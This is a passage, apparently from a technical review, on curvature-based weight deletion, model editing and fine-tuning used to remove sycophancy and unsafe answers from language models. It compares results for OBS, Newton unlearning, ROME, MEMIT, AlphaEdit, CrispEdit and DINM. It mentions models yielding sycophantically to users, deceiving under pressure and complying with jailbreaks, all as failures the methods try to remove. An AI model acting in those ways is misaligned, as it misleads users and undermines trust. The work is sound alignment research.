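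Compensation might also make it possible to delete more weights. B-TAP spares every weight that ranks high for the retain set, which in Llama seems to have protected most of the weights that were candidates for deletion to remove harmful answers. Some of those weights may have inputs that other inputs can largely replace. Deleting them and compensating could remove more of the target behaviour for the same damage. Some of that behaviour remains to be removed, since the pruned Llama model still gave in to users on more than a third of the questions.

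## When does the second-order prediction fail?

Deleting more weights and relying on compensation to repair the damage works only if the quadratic approximation predicts the damage reasonably well. The prediction can fail if the curvature matrix is nearly singular, the model never finished training, or the edit is too large. Of the evidence below, only the pruning results test compensation. The rest comes from unlearning methods that don't delete weights and from work that uses curvature to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data.

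### A nearly singular matrix

When the loss is almost flat in some direction, the Hessian is nearly singular, meaning it is close to having no inverse. Inverting it then turns small errors in the estimated curvature into large weight changes.

Take a linear unit with two weights of 1. On the retain set, the first input has an average square of 1, while the second is almost silent, with an average square of 0.0001. The inputs are unrelated, but a sample of about 100 examples can easily show a correlation of 0.1 by chance. The estimates are then

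H = [[1, 0.001], [0.001, 0.0001]], so that H⁻¹ ≈ [[1.01, −10.1], [−10.1, 10,101]].

When OBS deletes the first weight, it raises the second from 1 to 11. It predicts that this will reduce the rise in loss from 0.5 to 0.495. The true rise is 0.505, so the mistake barely affects the loss on the retain set. But on an unusual input where x₂ is 1, the adjustment adds an error of 10 to the output.

Damping of 0.01 prevents this, because the second weight then rises by only 0.001/(0.0001 + 0.01), or about 0.1. The same damping also blocks useful compensation. If there were a real correlation of 0.9, undamped OBS would raise the second weight by 90 and cut the rise in loss to 0.095. With damping, the weight would rise by only 0.9 and the loss by 0.492. More data could distinguish a real correlation from a chance one, which damping cannot do.

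Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*, studied this problem in Newton unlearning, which changes all the weights by −H⁻¹g instead of deleting any. Here H and g are the curvature and slope of the loss on the retain set. This divides the slope along each eigenvector of H by the curvature in that direction. In a small image classifier, many of these curvatures were at or near zero, and their number grew during training. Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on the ToFU benchmark of fictional authors, showed the same cluster around zero, along with some negative values.

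When the curvature is negative, damping can make the weight change larger instead of smaller. If the curvature is −0.0009, adding damping of 0.001 leaves 0.0001, so the method multiplies the slope by 10,000. Without damping, the multiplier would be about 1,100 in size. The damping has to be well above the size of the most negative curvature.

### Letting the damping grow with the step

The remedy from Bui and colleagues adds a cubic penalty, (L/6)‖δ‖³, to the quadratic approximation. ‖δ‖ is the length of the weight change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and L is an upper bound on how fast the curvature changes as the weights move. The solution is the same as a damped Newton step with damping (L/2)‖δ‖, so longer steps get more damping. In a one-dimensional example with a slope of 0.01 and no curvature, fixed damping of 0.001 gives a step of 10, while the cubic penalty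 with L = 5 gives a step of 0.063.

CuReNU is the exact version. CuReNUS, a version that needs less computation, works from small batches of data and never builds the Hessian. One test was to remove one class of clothing from the image classifier, which had 20,728 weights.

| Method | Length of update | Accuracy on forgotten class, % | Accuracy on retained images, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 86.0 | 89.9 |
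| Retrained | – | 0.0 | 91.2 |
| Newton, ignoring zero curvatures | 3,709 | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| Newton, damping of 0.001 | 839 | 0.5 | 10.1 |
| CuReNU | 0.36 | 1.4 | 88.7 |
| CuReNUS | 0.38 | 0.1 | 90.9 |
| SCRUB | Not reported | 0.0 | 92.7 |

Both ordinary Newton methods reduced the classifier to chance accuracy. Ignoring the directions with exactly zero curvature doesn't help, because those with almost zero curvature remain. But the comparison includes only one, small damping value. CuReNU usually used more damping, so a well-chosen constant value might have worked nearly as well as CuReNU. SCRUB, which uses no curvature, did slightly better than either cubic method.

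The cubic penalty still has a setting, L, that the user must choose. Bui and colleagues used L = 5 for this classifier and 400 for Llama-2 on ToFU, and they suggest raising L until the method converges. Results varied little with L. But in a separate test on the same clothing data, they estimated that CuReNU's convergence guarantee requires an L of roughly 70, so the main experiment probably ran without that guarantee. CuReNU also took over 100 times as long as retraining the small classifier, though CuReNUS took about half as long.

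The results are weaker on language models. Bui and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on ToFU with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, and then unlearned authors in the dataset over five rounds. CuReNUS lowered the overlap with the answers to be forgotten from 0.63 to 0.46, compared with 0.39 for retraining. Overlap with the retained answers was 0.48, compared with 0.57 for retraining. When they fine-tuned all the weights instead, no unlearning method beat leaving the model unchanged on their combined score, which measures closeness to retraining. The unchanged model scored 0.67 and CuReNUS scored 0.60. This result comes from a single run, but full fine-tuning is the setting closest to editing a whole language model.

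### Damping as a source of error

Some methods add damping implicitly. A common way to avoid inverting H is to add up a series of J terms, each scaled by a constant α. Along a direction with no curvature, every term contributes α, so the total is αJ. With α = 0.01 and J = 1,000, the multiplier is 10, the same as with damping of 0.1. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that stopping the series early affects the flattest directions most.

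The paper also tested whether those directions matter by using curvature to predict how particular training examples had influenced a model. On two sets of small images, the predictions became clearly worse when they used only the high-curvature directions. Flat directions therefore carry information about what a model learned from its data, and heavy damping discards part of it. Consistent with this, models lost rare facts when Merullo and colleagues deleted flat directions.

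Damping can also distort comparisons between methods. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) left it out when comparing approximations to the Hessian, because the same constant would have biased some of them more than others.

There is little direct evidence on how much damping a language model needs. Kudelya and Shirnin (2025), in *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, divided the forget-set gradient by a damped diagonal Fisher matrix to remove documents from OLMo-7B. Accuracy on general knowledge was 35% with damping of 0.00005 and 48% with damping of 0.0008 and 0.001. The run with the least damping also had the highest learning rate and the most passes through the data, so its lower accuracy may be unrelated to damping.

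### A model that has not finished training

OBS ignores the slope of the loss, which is safe only at a minimum, where the slope is zero. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and outputs w². The weight is 1, the correct answer is 1.5 and the loss is half the squared error, so the slope is −1 and the curvature is 3. If an edit raises the weight by 0.1, OBS predicts that the loss will rise by 0.015, but it actually falls by 0.083.

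One response is to keep the slope, as *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) does when it scores weights for deletion. In compensation, though, this has an awkward consequence. Adding gᵀδ to the earlier derivation changes the update for deleting weight q to

δ = −H⁻¹g − λH⁻¹e_q.

The second term deletes the weight and compensates for it. The first is an ordinary Newton step that continues training on the retain set. This step may lower the loss, but it also changes the model in ways unrelated to the deletion, which are unwanted side effects for someone who wants everything else to stay the same.

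K-FADE and CrispEdit avoid the problem by measuring how far the model's outputs move instead of how much its loss rises. If J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, an edit δ changes the outputs by about Jδ, and the first non-zero term of such a measure is

½(Jδ)ᵀM(Jδ) = ½δᵀ(JᵀMJ)δ,

where M is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs and JᵀMJ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. In the example, J is 2 and M is 1, so the matrix is 4. It predicts an output difference of 0.020, and half the squared change in output is really 0.022. The true curvature is 3 because the Hessian also includes the remaining-error term, which here is −0.5 × 2.

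The Gauss-Newton matrix can still be nearly singular, so it needs damping too. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the damped version calculates the effect of placing more weight on a training example while penalising any move away from the current parameters. This effect is well defined even for a model that hasn't finished training, but the calculation describes a model near the current one, which may differ from the one that retraining would produce.

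### An edit that is too large

The quadratic approximation also assumes that curvature stays constant during the edit. If curvature changes by at most L per unit of distance and the prediction includes the slope, the error in the predicted loss is at most (L/6)‖δ‖³. Halving the edit's length therefore cuts this limit to an eighth. Splitting the edit into ten equal steps in the same direction, and recalculating the slope and curvature before each, cuts the limit on the total error to a hundredth, because the limit for each of the ten steps is a thousandth of the original.

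Deleting a weight means taking it all the way to zero, but one could do this in small steps, using the general rule described earlier to make a tenth of the change each time. Pruning methods more often delete a few weights, recalculate and then delete some more, as *The LLM Surgeon* does.

Offergeld, Chidiac and colleagues (2024), in *Subspace Node Pruning*, measured how much these repetitions matter. They compared *The LLM Surgeon* with their own method, SNP, which uses the same curvature estimates and the same kind of compensation but adds up the predicted damage differently. SNP orders the units of a layer and counts, for each unit, only the activity that cannot be predicted from the units before it. In the earlier two-weight example, this gives the correct total of 1.8, while adding the OBS saliencies gives only 0.36.

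The figures are perplexities for Llama-2-7B, which scores 5.12 before pruning.

| Weights removed | Steps | *The LLM Surgeon* | SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 7,237 | 5.89 |
| 10% | 5 | 5.27 | 5.49 |
| 30% | 1 | 4,791 | 19.1 |
| 30% | 5 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 13,169 | 242 |
| 50% | 5 | 7,986 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 40 | 15.7 | 14.9 |

Removing a tenth of the weights in one step destroyed the model under one way of counting but hardly harmed it under the other. Most of the failure here came from ignoring how the deleted units interact, an error within the quadratic approximation. A plot of predicted against actual loss for six matrices in OPT-125M supports this. When Offergeld and colleagues pruned heavily in one step, *The LLM Surgeon* underestimated the damage, and SNP's predictions were closer for five of the six matrices.

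Correct addition within each layer doesn't remove the need for small steps. At 50%, SNP's perplexity fell from 242 with one step to 14.9 with 40. The rest of the error could come from interactions between layers, which SNP also ignores, or from curvature that changes as the model changes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

Recalculating curvature takes time, so some methods for large models skip it. When Ikram and colleagues edited a small image network, they recalculated the flat directions whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%. For language models, their standard procedure calculates the curvature once and reuses it throughout the edit.

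### What can be guaranteed?

For some simple models, a Newton step can be proved to match retraining. Suppose a model consists of one number, fitted to 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising the average of half the squared error. The best fit is their mean, 4. At 4, the loss on just 1, 2 and 3 has slope 2 and curvature 1. The Newton step to remove the 10 therefore subtracts 2/1 from 4 and gives 2, the same value retraining would give.

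Guo, Goldstein and colleagues extended this idea in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2020) to other models with convex losses, which never curve downwards. For these models the step is only approximately right, but if the curvature is at least m everywhere, the distance to the retrained weights is at most the slope remaining after the step divided by m. With a remaining slope of 0.001 and m = 0.1, the weights are off by at most 0.01.

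Random noise can then hide the difference. Certified unlearning requires that, for any set of possible models, the chance of unlearning producing one of them exceeds the chance of retraining doing so by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small constant τ. The same must hold with the two reversed. A standard way to achieve this is to add Gaussian noise to every weight with standard deviation

(distance bound) × √(2 ln(1.25/τ)) / ε.

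For ε = 1 and τ = 0.00001, the noise scale is about 4.8 times the distance bound, so a loose bound adds a lot of unnecessary noise.

None of this applies to an ordinary deep network. The smallest curvature is zero or negative, so dividing by it gives no useful limit. The loss also has many minima, so a small slope does not show that the weights are near those retraining would reach. Two networks can even compute the same function with weights that are far apart, because their neurons are in a different order. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that matching the retrained model's loss is necessary for unlearning but not sufficient.

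Gu and colleagues made the same point in 2024, when they adapted Newton unlearning to language models. Besides Fisher Removal, described earlier, they proposed Fisher Forgetting, which only adds noise. It adds more noise in directions where the retain loss is flatter, but a sixteenfold drop in curvature only doubles the noise. To limit the total noise over repeated removals, they start the curvature estimate from a damping value of 1. This limits how far the weights move but does not guarantee that the model forgets. It also makes the noise almost uniform across directions where the curvature is far below 1.

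*The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (Hu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) presents a theory that covers some non-convex models. In its setting, a model learns a series of tasks and must later forget some of them. Training on each task penalises moving away from the previous weights. If the loss's curvature is never below −0.5, for example, a penalty with curvature 1 keeps the total at 0.5 or more, and the Newton argument works again. The theory also assumes that each round of training finds an exact minimum and that the weights stay within a limited region around their starting point.

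The guarantee weakens quickly when the loss curves downwards. In its simplest version, each later task multiplies the bound on the remaining error by λ/(μ + λ), where λ is the penalty's curvature and μ is the lowest curvature of the loss. With λ = 1 and μ = −0.5, that factor is 2, so the bound grows about a millionfold after 20 tasks.

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on 30 image tasks, training only a three-layer head on top of an existing network. For their Gauss-Newton version, the bound on the distance from the retrained weights was 0.022, and the measured distance was 0.004. Accuracy stayed close to that of retraining even when the noise was based on the bound. But a language model's sycophancy probably depends on weights throughout the network, and most of those come from training without such a penalty. Such a certificate also concerns the influence of particular training data,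 so it would not show that a behaviour was gone.

### What can be caught before release?

Simple checks on the update and the retain set should catch many numerical failures, although this is an inference from the formulas, not an established procedure. The easiest check is the length of the update. In Bui and colleagues' experiment, the Newton updates that ruined the classifier were thousands of times longer than the ones that worked. Another check is to repeat the calculation with ten times the damping, or with a fresh sample of retain data. In the example with the nearly silent input, a new sample might lower the second weight instead of raising it, which would show that the compensation was noise. The retain loss would give little warning in that example, because its predicted and actual rises differed by only 0.01.

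Applying half of an edit can show whether the full edit is too large. If the quadratic approximation holds, the half edit should change the outputs about a quarter as much as the full edit does. If the full edit does much more than four times the damage of the half edit, it needs to be made in smaller steps. Comparing predicted and actual damage after deleting groups of weights would reveal the interactions that *The LLM Surgeon* missed.

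These checks can't reveal damage to behaviour that the retain set leaves out, and they can also miss damage that appears only when the model generates its own text. The loss on a retain example scores each token given the correct preceding text. In a conversation, the model continues from its own words, so one early mistake can spoil the rest of the answer. Ikram and colleagues found that several model-editing methods did well when the test supplied the correct text but badly when the model had to write its own answers. Testing an edit meant to remove sycophancy would therefore require whole conversations in which users press both false claims and good corrections.

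## How does it compare with model editing?

Model editing methods change weights to alter some of a model's behaviour while trying to keep the rest the same, and the best known of them use almost the same formula as Optimal Brain Surgeon. They don't delete weights, so the experiments below test a related use of curvature, not compensation itself. But editing studies often make thousands of changes to one model and then test its general abilities, which few deletion studies do.

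### ROME and the OBS update

ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues used to move the Space Needle to Paris, treats a feed-forward matrix W as a memory. The matrix's input when the model reads a subject's name is the key, k. Its output, Wk, is the value, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. An edit takes three steps:

1. Put 50 short random texts before the subject's name, record the matrix's input at the last token of the name each time, and average these inputs to get k.
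2. Use gradient descent to find an output v that makes the model predict the new answer. A penalty discourages any change in how the model completes "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that Wk equals v and its outputs on ordinary text change as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

Δ = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Here C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are inputs that W receives on Wikipedia text. The update has rank one, so every row of W changes by a multiple of the same vector. For the same text, C is half the Hessian that layer-wise OBS inverts. The factor of two cancels because C⁻¹ appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

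For one row w of the matrix, the two updates look like this:

| Method | Requirement | Change to the row |
|---|---|---|
| OBS | Weight q becomes 0 | −w_q × H⁻¹e_q / (e_qᵀH⁻¹e_q) |
| ROME | The output on k becomes v | (v − w·k) × C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k) |

ROME and OBS are both cases of the general constrained rule derived earlier. If the key is e_q, so that only input q is active, and the new value is zero, ROME would delete every weight in column q and adjust the other columns exactly as OBS does.

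Both methods also have the weakness that reducing the change on common inputs can increase it on rarer ones. In the earlier two-weight example, suppose the output on (1, 0) has to rise from 1 to 3. ROME changes the weights from (1, 1) to (3, −0.6), whereas raising the first weight alone would give (3, 1). On the common input (1, 1), ROME moves the output from 2 to only 2.4, instead of 4. But on the rarer input (1, −1), it moves the output from 0 to 3.6, instead of 2.

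ROME does well at single edits. Meng and colleagues tested it on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, using 2,000 invented facts from their CounterFact dataset. After an edit, the model preferred the new answer to the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. On prompts about similar subjects, it preferred the true answer in 78.9% of cases, down from 83.0% before editing. Plain fine-tuning inserted the facts equally well, but the model then preferred the true answer about similar subjects in only 10.3% of cases.

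### From one fact to thousands

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extends the method to many facts at once. The result, MEMIT, replaces ROME's exact requirement with a compromise between old and new associations:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, and R holds the gaps between the desired and current outputs. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old associations count. For a single fact, MEMIT moves the weights in the same direction as ROME but closes only s/(1 + s) of the gap, where s = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. In the example above, with the constant set to 1, s is 2.78 and the edit closes 74% of the gap.

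MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers (six in GPT-J). It edits them in order and remeasures the remaining gap before each one, so edits to later layers can correct for what earlier edits left out.

With 10,000 CounterFact edits, GPT-J preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases after MEMIT and 50.2% after ROME, which had to insert the facts one at a time. The test compares two answers, so guessing would give 50%. MEMIT lowered the score on similar subjects from 83.5% to 73.7%.

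MEMIT is less reliable when facts are edited one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this and found that the edits increasingly affected other facts in the model.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, responded by restricting where an edit may go. They collect keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀ and find the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue of zero is a pattern of input that none of those facts uses. If P projects onto these unused patterns, then ΔPK₀ = 0 for any update Δ, so the layer's output on all 100,000 facts stays exactly the same. The update is

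Δ = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method also tries to preserve.

In practice, eigenvalues are rarely zero, so Fang and colleagues treat directions with eigenvalues up to 0.01 as unused, which makes the guarantee approximate. The guarantee also doesn't cover keys outside the sample. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But its score on similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, probably because similar subjects have similar keys.

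Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores and then made more edits. On Llama-3-8B, the share of successful edits fell from 99% after 2,000 edits to 49% after 5,000, then partly recovered to 69% after 10,000. After roughly 5,000 edits, the model's scores also dropped on general knowledge and on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses the right requests, although none of the edits were meant to change its refusals. The method largely failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, whose layers have a different structure. Even after 2,000 edits, the models often wrote incoherent text, and Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the editing or a fault in the released code was responsible.

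### Training only along flat directions

CrispEdit, which Ikram and colleagues released in February 2026, needs no keys or values. It fine-tunes the model on the new answers but removes part of each gradient:

1. Use Wikipedia text to find each edited matrix's K-FAC directions and rank them by curvature, as Merullo and colleagues did.
2. Protect the sharpest directions until they make up a chosen share of the total curvature, either 70% or 90% in the main tests.
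3. At each training step, express the gradient in terms of these directions and set its components along the protected ones to zero.
4. Convert the gradient back and use it to update the weights.

Merullo and colleagues deleted the weight components along the flat directions. CrispEdit keeps those components and adds the edit to them, so it does not necessarily cause the same losses in arithmetic and recall of rare facts.

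CrispEdit's use of Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step separately, may weaken the protection. If the rescaling comes after the projection, as the published algorithm suggests, the weights can still move somewhat along protected directions.

Ikram and colleagues prove that the edit directions AlphaEdit allows are a subset of those allowed by their method, CrispEdit. AlphaEdit requires an edit to leave a layer's output unchanged on every retained input. Later layers then receive the same numbers as before, so the model's output on those inputs doesn't change and the Gauss-Newton curvature along the edit is zero. CrispEdit therefore allows the edit too. CrispEdit can also allow edits that AlphaEdit forbids. If one of the layer's outputs has no effect on later layers for any of the retained text, CrispEdit can change that output freely. This freedom is useful if the later layers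 respond to that output on the edited prompts, but its safety depends on how complete the retain set is.

The proof covers a single layer and directions with exactly zero curvature. In practice, both methods use cut-offs, and the subset relation can then fail. For example, AlphaEdit may allow edits along a direction that the retained inputs barely use, while CrispEdit may protect that direction because the loss is very sensitive to the output it affects.

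Ikram and colleagues ran a small experiment to test which matrix protects a model best. They trained LeNet-5, an early image classifier, to 99% accuracy on handwritten digits and then fine-tuned it on pictures of clothing. They removed the protected part of each gradient using five different matrices: the exact Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix, K-FAC, EK-FAC and the covariance of each layer's inputs. They tried many cut-offs for each.

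The exact Hessian gave the best trade-off between learning clothing and remembering digits. The Gauss-Newton matrix came close, and K-FAC and EK-FAC followed it reasonably well. The input covariance, which ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and layer-wise OBS use, did clearly worse. This result favours K-FAC over the input covariance for compensation too, although the experiment used a tiny network and involved no deletion.

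### Three thousand edits to Llama-3

The main experiment made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows the results for ZsRE, a set of factual questions. The model wrote its own answers, and another model graded them. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests mathematical word problems, and IFEval measures the ability to follow instructions. LocBF-FT fine-tunes only one carefully chosen layer and does not use curvature.

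| Method | Edits correct, question in a template, % | Edits correct, question alone, % | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 73.5 | 69.3 | – |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9 h 27 min |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 47.7 | 7 h 19 min |
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 4 min 32 s |
| LocBF-FT | 69.5 | 25.2 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 70.1 | 22 min 15 s |
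| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 76.0 | 67.9 | 4 min 6 s |

CrispEdit inserted the most facts here and did no measurable harm to general ability. Its 2.5-point gain on GSM8K could be chance, because the test had only 200 questions and a margin of error of about six points. The running time probably excludes the curvature calculation, which can be done once and reused.

Plain fine-tuning is the most informative comparison because the projection is the main difference between the two methods. Fine-tuning barely changed the MMLU score but lowered GSM8K by 23.5 points and IFEval by 24.3, and the projection prevented nearly all of this loss. LocBF-FT, which uses no second-order calculation, also prevented it but inserted fewer facts. Showing that compensated deletion needs the inverse Hessian would require beating a baseline of this kind.

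Plain fine-tuning, like some other editing methods, does well only when the test supplies the correct preceding text. It then scores 99.1%, level with CrispEdit and well ahead of AlphaEdit's 86.7%. When the model has to write the answer itself, fine-tuning drops to 46.8% and falls behind AlphaEdit. For example, when asked about the status of a rare bird, the fine-tuned model correctly answered "endangered species" but then kept repeating the phrase. A test that supplies the answer and stops at its last token can't detect the repetition.

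CrispEdit's lead is less consistent than it looks in the table. When the model received the question alone, AlphaEdit inserted more facts than CrispEdit on the two other datasets (50.5% against 38.4% on CounterFact and 73.9% against 28.4% on WikiBigEdit), though it did more damage to general ability on both. On the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, CrispEdit's ZsRE edits lowered IFEval from 48.3 to 32.8, much more than the average loss of under 1% reported in the paper's abstract.

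The results also depend on the cut-off. On CounterFact, protecting only 50% of the curvature instead of 90% left the GSM8K score at 43.5. For each dataset, Ikram and colleagues report results with a cut-off at or near the best they tried, but they ran the rival methods with the original authors' settings. There seems to be no independent test of CrispEdit, so it isn't clear how much of its advantage would remain if the rival methods were also tuned for each dataset.

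Protecting these broad abilities took surprisingly little data. The GSM8K score stayed at 75.0 with 100 Wikipedia samples but fell to 57.5 with 10. The compression studies described earlier found that web text alone protected coding and mathematics badly, but those methods removed at least half of a model's weights, while CrispEdit changes five matrices. These benchmarks would not detect a narrower loss, such as the model accepting good corrections less often.

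### Replacing an answer and deleting a behaviour

Model editing requires specifying a replacement output, whereas deletion leaves the new output to be determined by the remaining weights. After deletion, the model mostly refused harmful requests. With K-FADE, which also specifies no replacement, the model sometimes produced a string of brackets.

An editor can be used for removal by making "I don't know" the new answer. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this on 40 facts that Llama-2-7B had learned in pretraining. Before editing, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.82. AlphaEdit reduced it to 0.08 on the facts to be forgotten and 0.69 on others. GradDiff, the fine-tuning method described earlier, reduced it to 0.30 and 0.62 respectively. When the questions were reworded, AlphaEdit's overlap on the forgotten facts rose only to 0.14.

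ROME and MEMIT badly damaged the model in the same test, with overlap near zero even on the facts to be kept. They did much better in another test with 80 facts, when Li and colleagues joined the questions in groups of five and gave each group one refusal. This grouping works only because many questions can share the answer "I don't know", whereas ordinary edits can rarely share an answer.

AlphaEdit did worse on facts the model had learned from later fine-tuning. On invented contracts, it cut overlap to 0.05 for the target, but it also reduced overlap from 1.0 to 0.25 for the contracts it was supposed to keep. The edited model also tended to produce odd words instead of a refusal, though this problem eased when the model first wrote a suitable refusal for each question.

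A new answer can also cover up the old one without erasing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which researchers used the model's internal activations and reworded questions to recover facts that had been deleted with ROME and MEMIT.

Sycophancy fits the usual form of an edit badly, because it has no subject whose name could supply a key and the right answer differs from question to question. Teaching the model that the answer to one question is C would not help, because that fact is already stored in the model. The edit has to change how a user's remark, such as "I think it's B", affects the answer.

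The MEMIT formula could still express an edit against sycophancy. The keys would be a layer's inputs when the user pushes a wrong answer, and the values would be its outputs on the same questions without the push. Users' valid corrections would go into C₀ with a high weight, to preserve the model's response to them. Pairing the prompts this way resembles the paired sentences in Fair-GPTQ. No study seems to have tried this edit, and it would have the same entanglement problem as compensated deletion.

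### Editing against unsafe behaviour

Several recent studies have applied editing to harmful answers, mostly with methods other than those above. Ikram and colleagues leave safety to future work. *EVA* (2026) comes closest in form, because it calculates weight changes directly to defend models against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It covers both text-only models and models that read images.

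The most careful check is of DINM, which compares a model's activations on safe and unsafe answers to find where to edit, then adjusts the weights there. Dong, Tang and colleagues applied it to several open models in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) and tested each on 50 attacks. With strong settings, DINM eliminated almost all unsafe answers. But Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B then produced almost nothing except repetition, such as "Car. Car. Car.", which a safety classifier counts as safe. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition.

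They also edited each model to remove ten unsafe behaviours one after another, testing for all ten after each edit. The number of failures fell steadily only in Llama-2-7B. Some models' answers became mostly repetition, and in Ministral-8B unsafe answers increased, apparently because the edits interfered with one another. Edits made in English mostly did not carry over to other languages, again with Qwen2-7B as the main exception.

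DINM doesn't use the inverse covariance or any other measure of curvature, so these failures aren't evidence against second-order methods in particular. Protecting high-curvature directions might prevent some of the repetition, as CrispEdit's projection did when the edits were facts. Running CrispEdit on the same attacks would test this if both unsafe and repetitive answers were scored as failures, as Dong and colleagues recommend.

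## How does it compare with retraining and steering?

Retraining replaces all of a model's weights, fine-tuning can change any of them, and steering changes the activations. None of the experiments below uses OBS compensation, so they show only how well the alternatives work. One steering method, however, applies nearly the same calculation to activations.

### Retraining without the target data

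McKinney and colleagues write the standard for data removal as θ ≈ θ_R, where θ_R stands for the weights that training on everything except the forget set would produce. Those weights also depend on random starting values and the order of the examples, so two retraining runs give two different models. ToFU avoids this problem by comparing the models' answers instead of their weights.

Retraining takes so much computation because it repeats the whole training run to remove a small part of the data. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs about 7 × 10²³ operations. A processor doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 23 years. Leaving out one document saves almost none of this work, and each new removal request requires another full run. The developer must also repeat the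 later stages, such as training the model to follow instructions. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) calls full retraining generally infeasible for modern language models. It is practical on ToFU only because the model learns about the invented authors in a short fine-tuning stage that is easy to repeat.

Retraining without the unwanted data removes everything the model learned only from that data, but the model may still have the knowledge. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a 2024 post about an experiment by Deeb and Roger, points out that a large model might guess forbidden facts from the data left after filtering. A stricter filter would start to harm the model's knowledge of related subjects.

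Many behaviours have no forget set, the training data that retraining would leave out. Ataee and Triantafillou distinguish "untraining", which removes the influence of particular data, from unlearning a broader concept or behaviour. A model retrained without the data is the standard for success only in untraining. McKinney and colleagues add that developers often don't know which training inputs gave a model a particular capability.

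Research reviewed by Shapira and colleagues links sycophancy to human ratings, so a developer could try to remove every comparison in which a rater preferred an agreeable wrong answer, but someone would have to identify them all. Part of the tendency may also come from ordinary text, where it is usually right to believe what the context says. Removing everything that teaches a model to trust context would presumably leave it unable to accept a correction. A developer therefore has to decide how much deference is appropriate and test for that.

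### Fine-tuning against sycophancy and deception

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports some of the broadest recent results. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods against ten failures, including sycophancy and deception. Each method trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and 98% of their methods against sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

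A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the remaining gap that it closes. For example, raising a benchmark result from 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the gap to 1. Chen and colleagues combine the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scores zero overall if there is any benchmark it doesn't improve.

For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and to most of the audits in which another model conversed with the trained one. For deception, defined here as stating under pressure something the model knows to be false, the best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

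The full system only partly reduced sycophancy, closing 23% and 29% of the gap in two separate runs. With pruning, the share of correct answers that the model gave up fell by 35% for Llama and 43% for Qwen on questions worded like the target set. Those figures come from different models and tests than the full system's, so they don't show that pruning works better.

Chen and colleagues checked for side effects on three tests, covering general knowledge, mathematical word problems and instruction following. They rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's, so a drop of several points on a short test could pass. None of the tests measures whether a model still accepts good corrections, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm abilities they did not measure.

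Fixing one failure can also make another worse. In a test on a production-grade model, Claude Sonnet 5 therefore wrote training data against all ten failures together, and attempts that significantly worsened any of them were rejected. The model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best data set, with around 2,400 examples, brought the model's audit score to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Nobody seems to have tested compensated deletion on a model of this kind.

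A single fine-tuning run takes little compute, but finding a good method takes many runs. The agents scored roughly 150 methods per failure, which comes to about 75 hours of training at half an hour each. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also inflates the result, though the unseen benchmark and the audits partly correct for this. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

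### Adding or removing a direction

Steering starts with a direction v in a layer's activations, usually a difference between two averages like the one Buchan used, scaled to length 1. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* writes the intervention as

h′ = h + αn̄v,

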